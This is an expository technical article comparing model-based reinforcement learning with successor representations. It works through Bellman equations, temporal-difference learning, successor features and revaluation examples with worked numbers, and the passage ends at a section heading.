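# Model-based reinforcement learning and successor representations: how they differ, whether one contains the other, and what each implies for inferring preferences

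## Background: rewards, policies and two ways of predicting the future

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how people and animals learn. An agent that acts now for a later result needs to predict the future, and it can learn more than one kind of prediction. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns what each action leads to next and chains these one-step predictions together to predict further ahead. Alternatively, it can learn a successor representation, which is a table of how often it will visit each state in the long run if it keeps behaving as it does now.

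### Markov decision processes

Model-based reinforcement learning and successor representations both start from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task in which an agent acts step by step. In a small example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), three squares stand in a column, with one exit above the top square and another below the bottom one. The agent moves up or down one square at a time. Leaving by the lower exit earns a reward of 1, every other move earns nothing, and the episode ends at either exit.

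A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as standing on the middle square. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as moving down. The transition probabilities, P(s′|s,a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Moving down from the middle square leads to the bottom square with probability 1, though for a robot whose wheels slip the probability might be 0.9. The reward R(s,a) is the number the agent can expect to collect for taking action a in state s, which in this example is 1 for moving down from the bottom square. If the reward depends only on the state, R(s) is enough. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always move down" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin on every square. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9,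 a reward of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This causes no problem in the column of squares, but a robot in a real maze sees only the stretch of wall in front of it, and two stretches may look alike, so it may not be able to tell where it is. One way to address this is to use predictive state representations, which describe the agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations.

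In an engineered agent, someone writes the reward function, R. In a person or an animal, R stands for whatever the agent wants, and an observer has to infer it from behaviour. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising a running total of rewards. Murphy notes that whether it holds depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Some goals are hard to express this way. For example, an agent in the video game Minecraft may have the task of shearing a sheep for its wool, and it can be hard to tell from a single state or step whether the agent has done so.

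### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s and following π

Here E stands for the expected (average) amount and rₜ for the reward at step t. Value differs from reward in that moving down from the top square gives no reward, but the square still has value because it is on the way to the rewarded exit. For an agent that always moves down, with γ = 0.9, the three squares from top to bottom have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

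Discounting keeps the total reward finite when a task has no end, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The extremes are less useful. With γ = 0 the agent looks no further than its next move, so only the bottom square has any value, and with γ = 1 distance doesn't matter, so all three squares are worth exactly 1. We can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. The agent can then expect to last about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second it looks roughly two seconds ahead.

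Adding up an endless series of rewards for every state would be laborious. The Bellman equation avoids this by tying the value of each state to the values of the states one step later. For a fixed policy π it reads:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

A state's value is the reward the agent expects there plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might pick and the states that might follow. The middle square's value is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the move earns no reward and the bottom square has a value of 1. Each state has one such equation, and anyone who knows P, R and π can solve them all together.

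Choosing between actions takes one more quantity, the value of taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

If an agent takes the action with the highest Q in every state, its new policy is at least as good as the old one. In a task with finitely many states and actions, an agent that keeps evaluating and improving its policy this way reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds.

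### The temporal-difference error and model-free learning

Usually the agent knows neither P nor R at the outset. It can still learn values, because every step it takes supplies a sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Suppose that it moves from s to s′ and collects a reward r. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This compares two estimates of the same thing. V(s) is what the agent expected before the step. The other estimate, r + γV(s′), combines what it has just received with what it expects from here on. A positive δ means that things turned out better than expected, a negative one that they turned out worse. The agent then shifts its old estimate by a fraction α of the error, its learning rate:

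V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

In the earlier column of squares, suppose an agent starts at the top and always moves down, with every estimate initially zero, γ = 0.9 and α = 1. On the first trip, δ is 0 until the last move, when δ = 1 and the bottom square's value becomes 1. On the second trip, the step from the middle square to the bottom one gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the middle square's value becomes 0.9. The reward affects the estimates one square further back on each trip, so the top square gets its value of 0.81 only on the third.

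The agent could instead wait until the end of each trip and average the totals it collected from each square onward. This also works, but the totals vary a lot from trip to trip when the world is random, and a task that never ends has no final total to average. Temporal-difference learning updates at every step, but each update relies on another estimate, V(s′), which may be wrong.

This kind of learning is model-free because the agent learns and stores the long-run value of states or actions directly, without predicting states. An agent with only state values would need P to know which action leads to the better state, so a model-free agent that has to choose actions commonly stores Q(s,a). Choosing then takes little computation, because the agent looks up the values for its present state and takes the action with the highest one. But a stored value is only a total, so an agent that stores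 0.81 for the top square has no record that this value came from an exit three moves away.

Brief bursts of activity in the midbrain's dopamine neurons resemble the temporal-difference error δ, and many researchers think the brain uses them to update its stored values. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes this view as well supported though "not entirely uncontroversial". Russek, Momennejad and colleagues also point out that updating stored values cannot fully explain behaviour, because people and animals sometimes adjust at once to a change further along the route, which an agent with only stored totals cannot do.

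### Two kinds of prediction

An agent that adjusts this readily must be predicting states as well as rewards. It might predict which state will follow each action, using a transition model, which is an estimate of P. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a transition model and the rewards, and computes the value of actions from them.

Or it might be answering "how often shall I be in each state from here on?" The answer to that is the successor representation, M:

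M(s,s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) ], starting from s₀ = s and following π

The term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits to s′, with later visits counting for less. The sum starts at t = 0, so the current state counts as the first visit. From the top square, an agent that always moves down has counts of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the top, middle and bottom squares. Papers differ on where the count starts, so anyone who combines formulas from several of them should check. *Predictive representations*, a long survey by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), starts at the next state, which changes the three counts to 0, 1 and 0.9.

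M contains no rewards, and neither does P. To get a value from M, the agent multiplies each count by the reward it expects in that state and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s,s′) R(s′)

Under the always-down policy, only the bottom square gives a reward, so the top square is worth 0.81 × 1. The Bellman equation gave the same value, but this calculation doesn't require chaining steps together.

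P describes only the environment, while M also depends on the policy. If the agent switches to moving up from the top square, it leaves immediately by the upper exit. Its count for the bottom square drops from 0.81 to 0, but the transition probabilities stay the same.

Carvalho and colleagues compare the two methods by how they answer questions about the future. An agent with a transition model can answer almost any such question by running the model forward, given enough computing time. A successor representation stores precomputed answers to certain questions, which saves computing time but makes it less flexible.

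Both grew out of work on temporal-difference learning around 1990. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a family of agents that learn a one-step model of the world. Between real steps, a Dyna agent uses this model to imagine steps, and learns from them by the same rule it applies to real ones. A shorter companion paper, *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, reports results for a maze on a six-by-nine grid. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the agent had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Halfway through its second trip, an agent without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal. Sutton credited Paul Werbos with having argued for the general idea in 1987.

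The successor representation came three years later and addressed a different problem. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, asked how an agent should represent states so that what it learns about one generalizes well to others. Dayan's answer was that two states should have similar representations if similar states follow them, and that temporal-difference methods can learn such representations. Researchers later used the successor representation as a theory of how people and animals plan.

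### Three questions about the two predictions

The practical differences between model-based reinforcement learning and successor representations matter to anyone building an agent, because the method determines what the agent must store, how much it must compute before acting, and which changes in the world it can easily handle. They matter just as much to an experimenter, who sees only an agent's choices and must find a change to which the two kinds of agent would respond differently.

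A second question is whether either prediction contains the other. M summarises many steps and P describes one, so P seems to be the richer of the two, and M should follow from it once the policy is known. Whether P can be recovered from M is less obvious and depends on which version of M the agent has learned.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, always rests on some assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Suppose an animal keeps heading for a blocked passage. It may want something on that side of the maze, or it may want only the food at the far end and be relying on predicted visit counts it learned before the passage was blocked. An observer who assumes the animal plans perfectly will lean towards the first explanation, and may credit the animal with a desire it does not have.

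### The islands and the boats

All three questions can be illustrated with one example, adapted from a treasure-hunting game that participants played online in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* (Kahn and Daw, 2025). The agent starts each round at a home island and sails to island A or island B. Each island has two merchant boats, and the agent picks one. The boat gives the agent either treasure, which is a reward of 1, or nothing, and the round ends.

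| Island | Boat | Chance of a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 0.15 |
| A | A2 | 0.85 |
| B | B1 | 0.325 |
| B | B2 | 0.675 |

The states are therefore the home island, the two islands and the four boats. An agent always reaches the island or boat it chooses. Only the boats give rewards. In the original game, the chances of reward changed every so often without warning, but here they keep these starting values unless a change is announced.

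## Learning a transition model and a successor representation from experience

An agent that has just arrived at the home island knows neither P nor M, and has to estimate one or the other from the moves it makes. A corridor of three states illustrates both procedures with less arithmetic than the islands. The agent starts in s1, moves to s2 and then to s3, and the episode ends when it leaves s3. Its only action is "move on". Visiting s3 earns a reward of 10, visiting the other two states earns nothing, and γ = 0.9.

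### Counting transitions, then planning

A model-based agent keeps a tally of its own moves. Whenever action a takes it from state s to state s′, it adds one to the count n(s,a,s′). Dividing this by n(s,a), the number of times it has taken a in s, gives an estimate of the transition probability:

P(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

If a robot tried to move down ten times and its wheels slipped once, it would estimate a probability of 0.9 for reaching the square below and 0.1 for staying put. It can estimate rewards similarly, by averaging the rewards it has received in each state.

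The counts cover only single steps, so the agent has to plan to get values from them. One standard method is value iteration. The agent sets V to zero everywhere and then sweeps through the states again and again, applying this update to each:

V(s) ← maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation again, except that the agent takes the total for the best action instead of averaging over a policy's actions. Carvalho and colleagues note that repeated sweeps lead to the optimal values if the model is accurate.

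In the corridor, the agent records every transition in one walk from s1 to the exit. It then calculates the values in three sweeps. The first gives s3 a value of 10, the second gives s2 a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the third gives s1 a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. One sweep would be enough if the agent worked backwards from the exit and used each new value immediately.

### Learning visit counts directly

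An agent that learns a successor representation estimates how often it will visit each state in the long run, and it updates these estimates as it acts, without learning a one-step model. The estimates form a matrix M, with a row for each starting state and a column for each state the agent might visit. Because M is defined for a fixed policy, we can average the transition probabilities over the policy's actions and write them as P(s,s′), without an action.

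Each row of M depends on the rows one step later. The agent is in s now, which counts as one visit. It then moves to some state s′, and its later visits are the ones it would expect if it started from s′, discounted by one extra step:

M(s,·) = e_s + γ Σₛ′ P(s,s′) M(s′,·)

Here M(s,·) means the whole row for s, and e_s is a row of zeros with a 1 in the column for s. Stacking the rows for all the states gives a single matrix equation, in which I is the identity matrix, with 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere:

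M = I + γPM

Subtracting γPM from both sides leaves (I − γP)M = I, so M is the inverse of the matrix I − γP:

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The same matrix is the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, which adds up the chances of being in each state now, one step from now, two steps from now and so on, discounted by γ for each step. For the corridor, its rows are [1, 0.9, 0.81], [0, 1, 0.9] and [0, 0, 1].

An agent that knew P could calculate M from this formula. (Whether it could also work backwards from M to P is a separate question.) An agent that doesn't know P can learn M from samples, by temporal-difference learning. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, give the update for a step from s to s′:

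M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α [ e_s + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·) ]

The update for the successor representation has the same form as the update for V, with e_s in place of the reward. The error in the brackets is a row of numbers, one for each state, and the agent can compute it without having received any reward.

Suppose M starts at zero and the step size α is 1, so each update completely replaces the old row. The table shows M after each walk through the corridor and the value of s1 the agent would calculate from it.

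| Walks completed | M(s1,·) | M(s2,·) | M(s3,·) | Value of s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 0, 0] | [0, 1, 0] | [0, 0, 1] | 0 |
| 2 | [1, 0.9, 0] | [0, 1, 0.9] | [0, 0, 1] | 0 |
| 3 | [1, 0.9, 0.81] | [0, 1, 0.9] | [0, 0, 1] | 8.1 |

On the first walk, every update looks ahead to a row that is still empty, so each state records only the visit to itself. After that, information moves back by one state per walk, as the reward did in the column of squares. With R as the list of rewards, the earlier formula for getting values from M covers all the states at once:

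V = MR

The rewards here are 0, 0 and 10, so the value of s1 is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the same as value iteration gave.

A step size of α = 1 works in the corridor because nothing there is random. If the next state varied, each new row would reflect only the latest outcome, so agents normally use a smaller α to average over many visits. The smaller α slows learning. At α = 0.5, the agent would value s1 at only about 1.0 after three walks.

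M can be useful before it is fully learned. In a task that never ends, each fully learned row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is always in some state. Rows that start at zero grow towards this total as the agent updates them, so a low total suggests a rarely visited state. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2020) used this to encourage exploration in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*, giving the agent a bonus that shrinks as the row total grows. They tested it on a chain of six states with a small, easily reached reward and a large reward that is hard to reach. Over 5,000 steps, a standard model-free agent collected an average total reward of about 25,000, and the same agent with the bonus collected about 1.2 million.

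### Storage, computation and data

How much each method stores depends on how the states connect. In a corridor of 1,000 states, a transition model needs 1,000 entries, because each state leads to only one place. M needs 500,500, because an agent starting in any state visits that state and every state further along. If any state could lead to any other, the model would usually be larger, since it needs a separate table for each action.

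Choosing an action takes much less computation with M than with a transition model. With 1,000 states and four actions, one sweep of value iteration can take 4 million multiplications, and planning may take many sweeps. An agent with M can compute a state's value with 1,000 multiplications. To compare actions, it also needs to know what follows each one. It can store this as an action-conditional successor representation, M(s,a,·), which holds the visit counts for taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. Comparing four actions then takes 4,000 multiplications. A model-based agent can reduce its computation by searching ahead only from its current state, but it still has to do that search before it acts.

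The model makes better use of limited experience. An agent with a model can combine any transition it has seen once with all the others, so one walk through the corridor was enough. The agent learning the successor representation needed three walks, because each update moved information back by only one state. But in their paper on temporal abstraction, Machado and colleagues write the learning procedure as a loop over stored transitions, so an agent that remembered its first walk could go over it three times and end up with the same M.

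Similar trade-offs appear in larger experiments. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared a planner that uses a learned model with five model-free methods. In one task, agents that saw only images had to move a dot from one room to another through a door. With just a few thousand recorded transitions, the planner reached the goal almost half the time, more often than any model-free method. With 3 million transitions from good-quality walks, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the model-free methods succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. The planner was also the only method that did well in mazes with new layouts, but it took about 100 times as long to run.

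The planner didn't always make the best use of poor data either. When none of the recorded walks passed through the door, its success rate fell to 34%, while one of the model-free methods still succeeded every time. That method learns to represent states so that the distance between two of them reflects the number of steps between them. None of the methods compared with the planner was a plain successor representation, so the experiment is more informative about the strengths and weaknesses of planning with a model than about M itself.

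### Dependence on the policy, and lost information

Because M depends on the policy, values computed from it can be too low for places where a better policy would earn more. Suppose an agent in the islands game learns M while picking boats by tossing a coin, with γ = 0.9. From island A, its discounted count is 0.45 for each of the two boats there, so the island is worth 0.45 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.45. Island B is worth 0.45 × 0.325 + 0.45 × 0.675, which is also 0.45. These values give the agent no reason to prefer either island.

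Value iteration assumes that the agent will pick the better boat when it gets there. It gives A a value of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and B a value of 0.9 × 0.675, or about 0.61, so a model-based agent would sail to A. If the agent with M starts to favour the better boats and keeps learning, its values will move towards these, because its counts will shift towards A2 and B2.

Adding up visits also hides when they happen. An entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive in two steps, or that it has a 90% chance of arriving in one step and otherwise never arrives. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, argue that an agent doesn't need the exact timing to make decisions. This is right if only the expected total discounted reward matters, since a reward in that state would be worth the same in both cases.

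The successor representation, M, is not right for every goal. For example, an animal might have two routes on which chance decides what it finds. On the first, half the time it finds food at step one and water at step two, and otherwise it finds nothing. On the second, it finds either food at step one or water at step two, with equal chances, but never both. The expected visits to food and water are the same on both routes, so M cannot show that only the first ever provides both on the same trip. A transition model can show this if its states record what the animal has found, because the animal can use the model to simulate whole trips.

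### Successor features

Tables stop being practical when there are too many states. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it may never be in exactly the same state twice. One solution is to describe each state by a short list of features, φ(s), and to predict how much of each feature the agent will encounter. These predictions are successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017:

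ψ(s) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and following π

The agent learns ψ with the same update as M, putting φ(s) in place of e_s. To get values, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a list of weights w:

R(s) = φ(s)·w, and therefore V(s) = ψ(s)·w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the corridor has two features, darkness and food. The first two states are dark and the third has food, so ψ(s1) = [1.9, 0.81]. If food has a weight of 10 and darkness a weight of 0, s1 is worth 8.1, as before. For an agent that also dislikes the dark, with a weight of −1, s1 is worth 8.1 − 1.9 = 6.2. If every state has its own feature, ψ is the same as M.

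Shorter lists save space but cannot represent some rewards. The two dark states have identical features, so no choice of weights can reward the agent for being in s2 but not in s1. Designers often pick the features by hand, but an agent can also learn them, for example by adjusting φ and w until φ(s)·w matches the rewards it receives.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to learn features without rewards. A neural network learns features of each state from which it can predict the features of the next several states. A second stage of training uses these features to predict long-run visits to states, so the method combines short-range and long-range prediction. According to the paper, if different states end up with similar features, the agent can learn good policies for fewer reward functions.

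In *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*, Janner (2021) points out that successor features are also limited because they are averages. If a robot turns left half the time and right half the time, its average position is in the middle, where it never goes. The average is enough to calculate a value when rewards are a weighted sum of the features, but the agent cannot use it to sample states it might reach.

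### Generating future states

To generate such examples, an agent can learn the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous states. If we again read γ as the probability that the agent carries on after each step, the successor measure is the probability distribution of the state in which it stops:

m(X|s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Pr(sₖ₊₁ is in X), starting with action a in state s and then following π

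Here X is any set of states and k runs from 0 upwards. The factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This definition starts counting at the next state, so M equals m multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), plus 1 for the current state.

In the corridor, we can treat the exit as a state that the agent never leaves. From s1, the agent stops in s2 with probability 0.1, in s3 with probability 0.09 and at the exit with probability 0.81. Multiplying the first two probabilities by 0.9/0.1 = 9 gives 0.9 and 0.81, which are the entries in M.

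Janner and colleagues trained neural networks, which they called gamma-models, to draw samples from this distribution. They trained them with a form of temporal-difference learning. For a recorded step from s to s′, the network's target is s′ with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise the target is a state that the network generates starting from s′ and the next action under the policy of interest. The recorded steps can come from any policy, because that next action comes from the policy of interest.

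With such a network, an agent can estimate the value of an action without simulating a journey step by step. The agent generates future states, averages their rewards, multiplies the average by γ/(1 − γ) and adds the reward for the current step. In the corridor, the average is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, and multiplying by 9 gives 8.1.

Later papers call these networks geometric horizon models, because the number of steps to the stopping point follows a geometric distribution. One of these papers, *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022), also uses the models to plan by combining policies.

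### How errors grow with distance

Both kinds of prediction become less reliable further into the future, but the errors arise at different times. With a transition model, they build up when the agent uses it. To predict 100 steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, a process known as a rollout. Suppose that a corridor has 101 states and each move forward is certain to succeed, but the model gives it a probability of 0.99. The error in each step is small, but the predicted chance of reaching the last state after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A model with this problem makes one-step predictions that match new data well, but its simulated journeys drift further from real ones the longer they run.

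An agent with a successor representation avoids rollouts, but errors can build up while it learns. It updates each row of M using the row for the next state, which is called bootstrapping, so an error in one row spreads to the rows for earlier states. If the corridor agent had wrongly learned a count of 1.2 for visits to s3 starting from s3, its count for s3 would be 1.08 from s2 and 0.972 from s1, and it would value s1 at 9.72 instead of 8.1.

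In large tasks, the network also makes a new fitting error at each update. In the worst case, these errors accumulate to 1/(1 − γ) times the size of a single error, which is 10 times at γ = 0.9 and 100 times at γ = 0.99. This problem shows up as an error in even a single long-range prediction made without a rollout, and the error grows when the network is trained for a longer horizon.

Janner suggests that the two approaches are views of the same problem, which is that the distant future is hard to predict. An agent can face this difficulty during training or when it uses what it has learned. It can also split the difficulty between the two stages by training a network with a moderate discount factor and chaining a few of its long jumps. Janner and colleagues calculated that a one-step model needs a rollout of 299 steps to cover 95% of the total discount weight at γ = 0.99. By the same formula,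 a model trained at γ = 0.9 needs only 29 jumps. Thakoor and colleagues expect a moderate discount factor to work better in practice than either extreme.

### Measured comparisons

Bootstrapping errors severely limited the first geometric horizon models. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps. The paper's method uses flow matching, in which a network learns which way to move random noise at each moment so that the noise gradually becomes a sample, in this case a future state.

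The simplest way to combine this with bootstrapping is to generate a finished sample with an older copy of the network and train the new copy to move noise towards it. An improved version trains the new copy to match the movements the older copy makes as it turns noise into a sample. Farebrother and colleagues show that this change makes the training signal less noisy, and that the benefit grows as γ approaches 1.

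They tested the methods on simulated control tasks, training each on the same 10 million recorded transitions. The table shows the mean squared error in the estimated values at γ = 0.99, which means looking about 100 steps ahead. The first two columns show results for two older kinds of generative network, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs).

| Task | GAN | VAE | Simple flow | Improved flow |
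|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a maze | 1,257 | 1,822 | 356 | 9 |
| Walker (two legs) | 3,691 | 2,458 | 225 | 28 |
| Cheetah | 2,463 | 1,284 | 229 | 135 |
| Quadruped | 2,635 | 1,156 | 525 | 142 |

In one maze task, they also trained the networks for horizons from 5 to 100 steps. The improved method stayed accurate at every horizon, while the other methods' errors rose sharply as the horizon grew, as expected from bootstrapping.

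These results compare long-range models only with each other. A follow-up, *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026), also compares a geometric horizon model with a one-step model that had the same network design and training procedure. The tasks were guiding a simulated four-legged robot through mazes and moving cubes with a robot arm. One planner used the one-step model to simulate sequences of single actions, and the other used the geometric horizon model to simulate sequences of policies, each lasting many steps. On the long tasks, the second planner's success rate was on average 201% higher, or about three times as high.

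Part of this gain came from the second planner's ability to switch between policies. Its success rate was 89% higher than that of a restricted version, which used the same long-range model only to pick a single policy at each step, without planning any switches. The comparison between the first and second planners therefore supports long-range prediction combined with switching, but doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

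Better accuracy at very long range also improved planning only slightly. At γ = 0.995, a horizon of about 200 steps, some of the states the model generated were on the wrong side of a wall. The researchers added a training rule that makes predictions for different horizons agree. In the largest maze, with one type of policy, this reduced the mismatch between generated and real future states by 28%, but across the tasks it raised planning success by about 5% in relative terms. The planner jumped 50 to 100 steps at a time, and at that range the model was already accurate enough to rank the policies correctly.

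## Updating choices after rewards, transitions or the policy change

After an agent has learned a task, a boat may start to give less reward, or a passage may lead somewhere new. Either change can make the agent's old policy a poor one. Every agent described so far can relearn by repeating the task often enough. They differ in what they do after seeing the change but before making the journey that leads to it. Experimenters use such changes, called revaluations, to test which choices an agent adjusts without new direct experience.

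### New rewards

Suppose an agent in the islands game has learned to take boat A2 on island A and boat B2 on island B. All four boats then visit the home island, where the agent learns that their chances of reward have changed. Kahn and Daw included such visits so that the agent could learn about the boats without sailing. We can ignore discounting because every boat is two steps from home.

Suppose the rewards at A1, A2, B1 and B2 change to 0.325, 0.675, 0.15 and 0.85. A model-based agent compares the best boat on each island, 0.675 against 0.85, and sails to B. An agent with a successor representation (a successor agent) has a row of visit counts for each island. Under its old policy, island A leads to A2 and island B leads to B2. Multiplying these counts by the new rewards also gives 0.675 and 0.85, so it also sails to B. A model-free agent can update its stored values for the boats, but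 its stored values for the islands are still 0.85 for A and 0.675 for B. It therefore sails to A, and its value for A can fall only through trips that yield less reward than that value.

The successor agent chose well because its old boat choices were still right. If the rewards for A1, A2, B1 and B2 are instead 0.675, 0.325, 0.85 and 0.15, the better boat on each island is the one the agent used to avoid. The model-based agent compares 0.675 with 0.85 and picks B. The successor agent's counts still reflect its old choices of A2 and B2, so it compares 0.325 with 0.15 and picks A. Once there, it can see that A1 is better and take it, but it gets 0.675 on average instead of 0.85.

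The table gives the island values each agent would calculate after these two changes and after a third one from the same game.

| New chances for A1, A2, B1, B2 | Model-based | Successor | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.325, 0.675, 0.15, 0.85 | A 0.675, B 0.85: picks B | A 0.675, B 0.85: picks B | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A |
| 0.675, 0.325, 0.85, 0.15 | A 0.675, B 0.85: picks B | A 0.325, B 0.15: picks A | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A |
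| 0.85, 0.15, 0.675, 0.325 | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A | A 0.15, B 0.325: picks B | A 0.85, B 0.675: picks A |

In the last row, the successor agent chooses wrongly, while the model-free agent chooses correctly only because its outdated values happen to favour A. An agent that combines new rewards with an old policy can therefore make a worse choice than one that ignores the new rewards.

More sailing will correct the mistake in the second row only if the agent explores. Each trip to A, where the agent now takes A1, shifts the row for A towards A1 and raises A's value. The row for B doesn't change unless the agent goes there. An agent that always picks the island with the higher value would therefore keep choosing A. Even with exploration, one visit to B would raise its value only from 0.15 to 0.5 at a step size of 0.5.

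Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes modelled on the psychologist Edward Tolman's rat experiments. In one, an agent wandered at random and learned M. The researchers then repeatedly placed it at a rewarded square, so it learned about the reward but not about any route there. On its first trial from the start, the successor agent took the shortest path. Under a random walk, squares nearer the rewarded square have higher discounted counts of future visits to it, so moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value leads straight there. A model-free agent had no basis for choosing a direction, even when the researchers let it look one step ahead.

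In another maze, the agent first learned to walk to a reward in one place, and a larger reward then appeared in a place its policy avoided. Russek and colleagues call this policy revaluation, because reaching the new reward requires different choices along the way. The successor agent kept heading for the smaller reward. The researchers tried a wide range of settings and found none that fixed this, so the failure comes from what the agent stores, not from how fast it learns.

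Keeping the counts from a random walk wouldn't solve the problem in general. The coin-tossing agent described earlier would still value both islands equally after every change in the table.

### New transitions

An agent can start in state 1 or state 2. State 1 leads to 3 and then 5, and state 2 leads to 4 and then 6. State 5 gives a reward of 10, state 6 gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. After a few walks, the agent has a count of 0.81 for state 5 in the row for state 1, and a count of 0.81 for state 6 in the row for state 2. It values state 1 at 8.1 and state 2 at 0.81, so it chooses state 1.

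If the two rewards swap, a successor agent adjusts immediately because its counts are still right. The values become 0.81 and 8.1, so it chooses 2. Suppose instead the rewards stay where they are but the transitions change, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The agent learns this by starting in 3 and in 4, without going back to 1 or 2.

A model-based agent changes two entries in its transition model. When it next plans, it computes a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for state 3 and therefore 0.81 for state 1. State 2 is now worth 8.1, so the agent chooses state 2. A model-free agent updates its values for states 3 and 4 but still has 8.1 for state 1 and 0.81 for state 2, so it chooses state 1.

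The successor agent also chooses 1. It has corrected the rows for states 3 and 4, but the row for state 1 still has 0.81 for state 5. Temporal-difference learning updates a row only when the agent leaves that row's state, so the agent won't start correcting the row for 1 until it walks from 1 to 3 again. Russek and colleagues blocked a corridor in their maze and let the agent discover the barrier from the square next to it. Back at the start, the agent set off towards the barrier.

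*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which people face both versions of this choice, and notes that researchers traditionally took success at either as a sign of model-based learning. But as the example shows, a successor agent would also succeed after the rewards are swapped.

### Correcting M after a transition changes

The most direct fix is to learn a one-step model and recompute M from it. In Russek and colleagues' version, the agent keeps estimates of P and of its own policy, and before each decision it calculates M from them as (I − γP)⁻¹. On the crossed paths, state 1 now leads to state 3 and state 3 to state 6 in the model, so the new row of M for state 1 has 1 for state 1 itself, 0.9 for state 3 and 0.81 for state 6. The agent values state 1 at 0.81 and chooses state 2.

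This agent has learned a transition model, and M is only a step in its calculation. It still fails to adjust to the second change on the islands, because it recomputes M for its old policy and gets 0.325 and 0.15 again. An engineer could easily fix this by letting the agent improve its policy with the new values and then recompute M. On the islands, the improved policy takes A1 and B1, and the recomputed values are 0.675 and 0.85. Russek and colleagues ruled out this fix because they assumed that, in the brain, one stage predicts states and a later stage adds the rewards, so the first stage can't use rewards to work out a better policy.

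An agent can also correct M without recomputing the whole table. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, use a matrix identity to do this when a barrier appears in a maze. Applied to the crossed paths, it works as follows. When the agent sees 3 lead to 6, it computes the usual temporal-difference error for the row of state 3:

Δ = e₃ + γM(6,·) − M(3,·)

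Normal learning would change only row 3. The identity changes the row of every state s, in proportion to how often the agent expects to visit 3 from there:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + M(s,3) Δ / (1 − Δ(3))

Here Δ is 0.9 for state 6, −0.9 for state 5 and 0 elsewhere, so the denominator is 1. From state 1, the count for state 3 is 0.9. The row for state 1 therefore gains 0.81 for state 6 and loses 0.81 for state 5, which makes it correct. The agent can then do the same for state 4.

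This repair needs an accurate M and the new transition, but no stored transition model. The agent must know that state 3 will always lead to state 6 from now on, because if transitions are random, a single surprising step would not justify replacing the old prediction. The corrected M is still for the old policy, which, as Piray and Daw point out, isn't enough for replanning in a maze where a barrier makes different turns necessary.

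### Replaying stored experience

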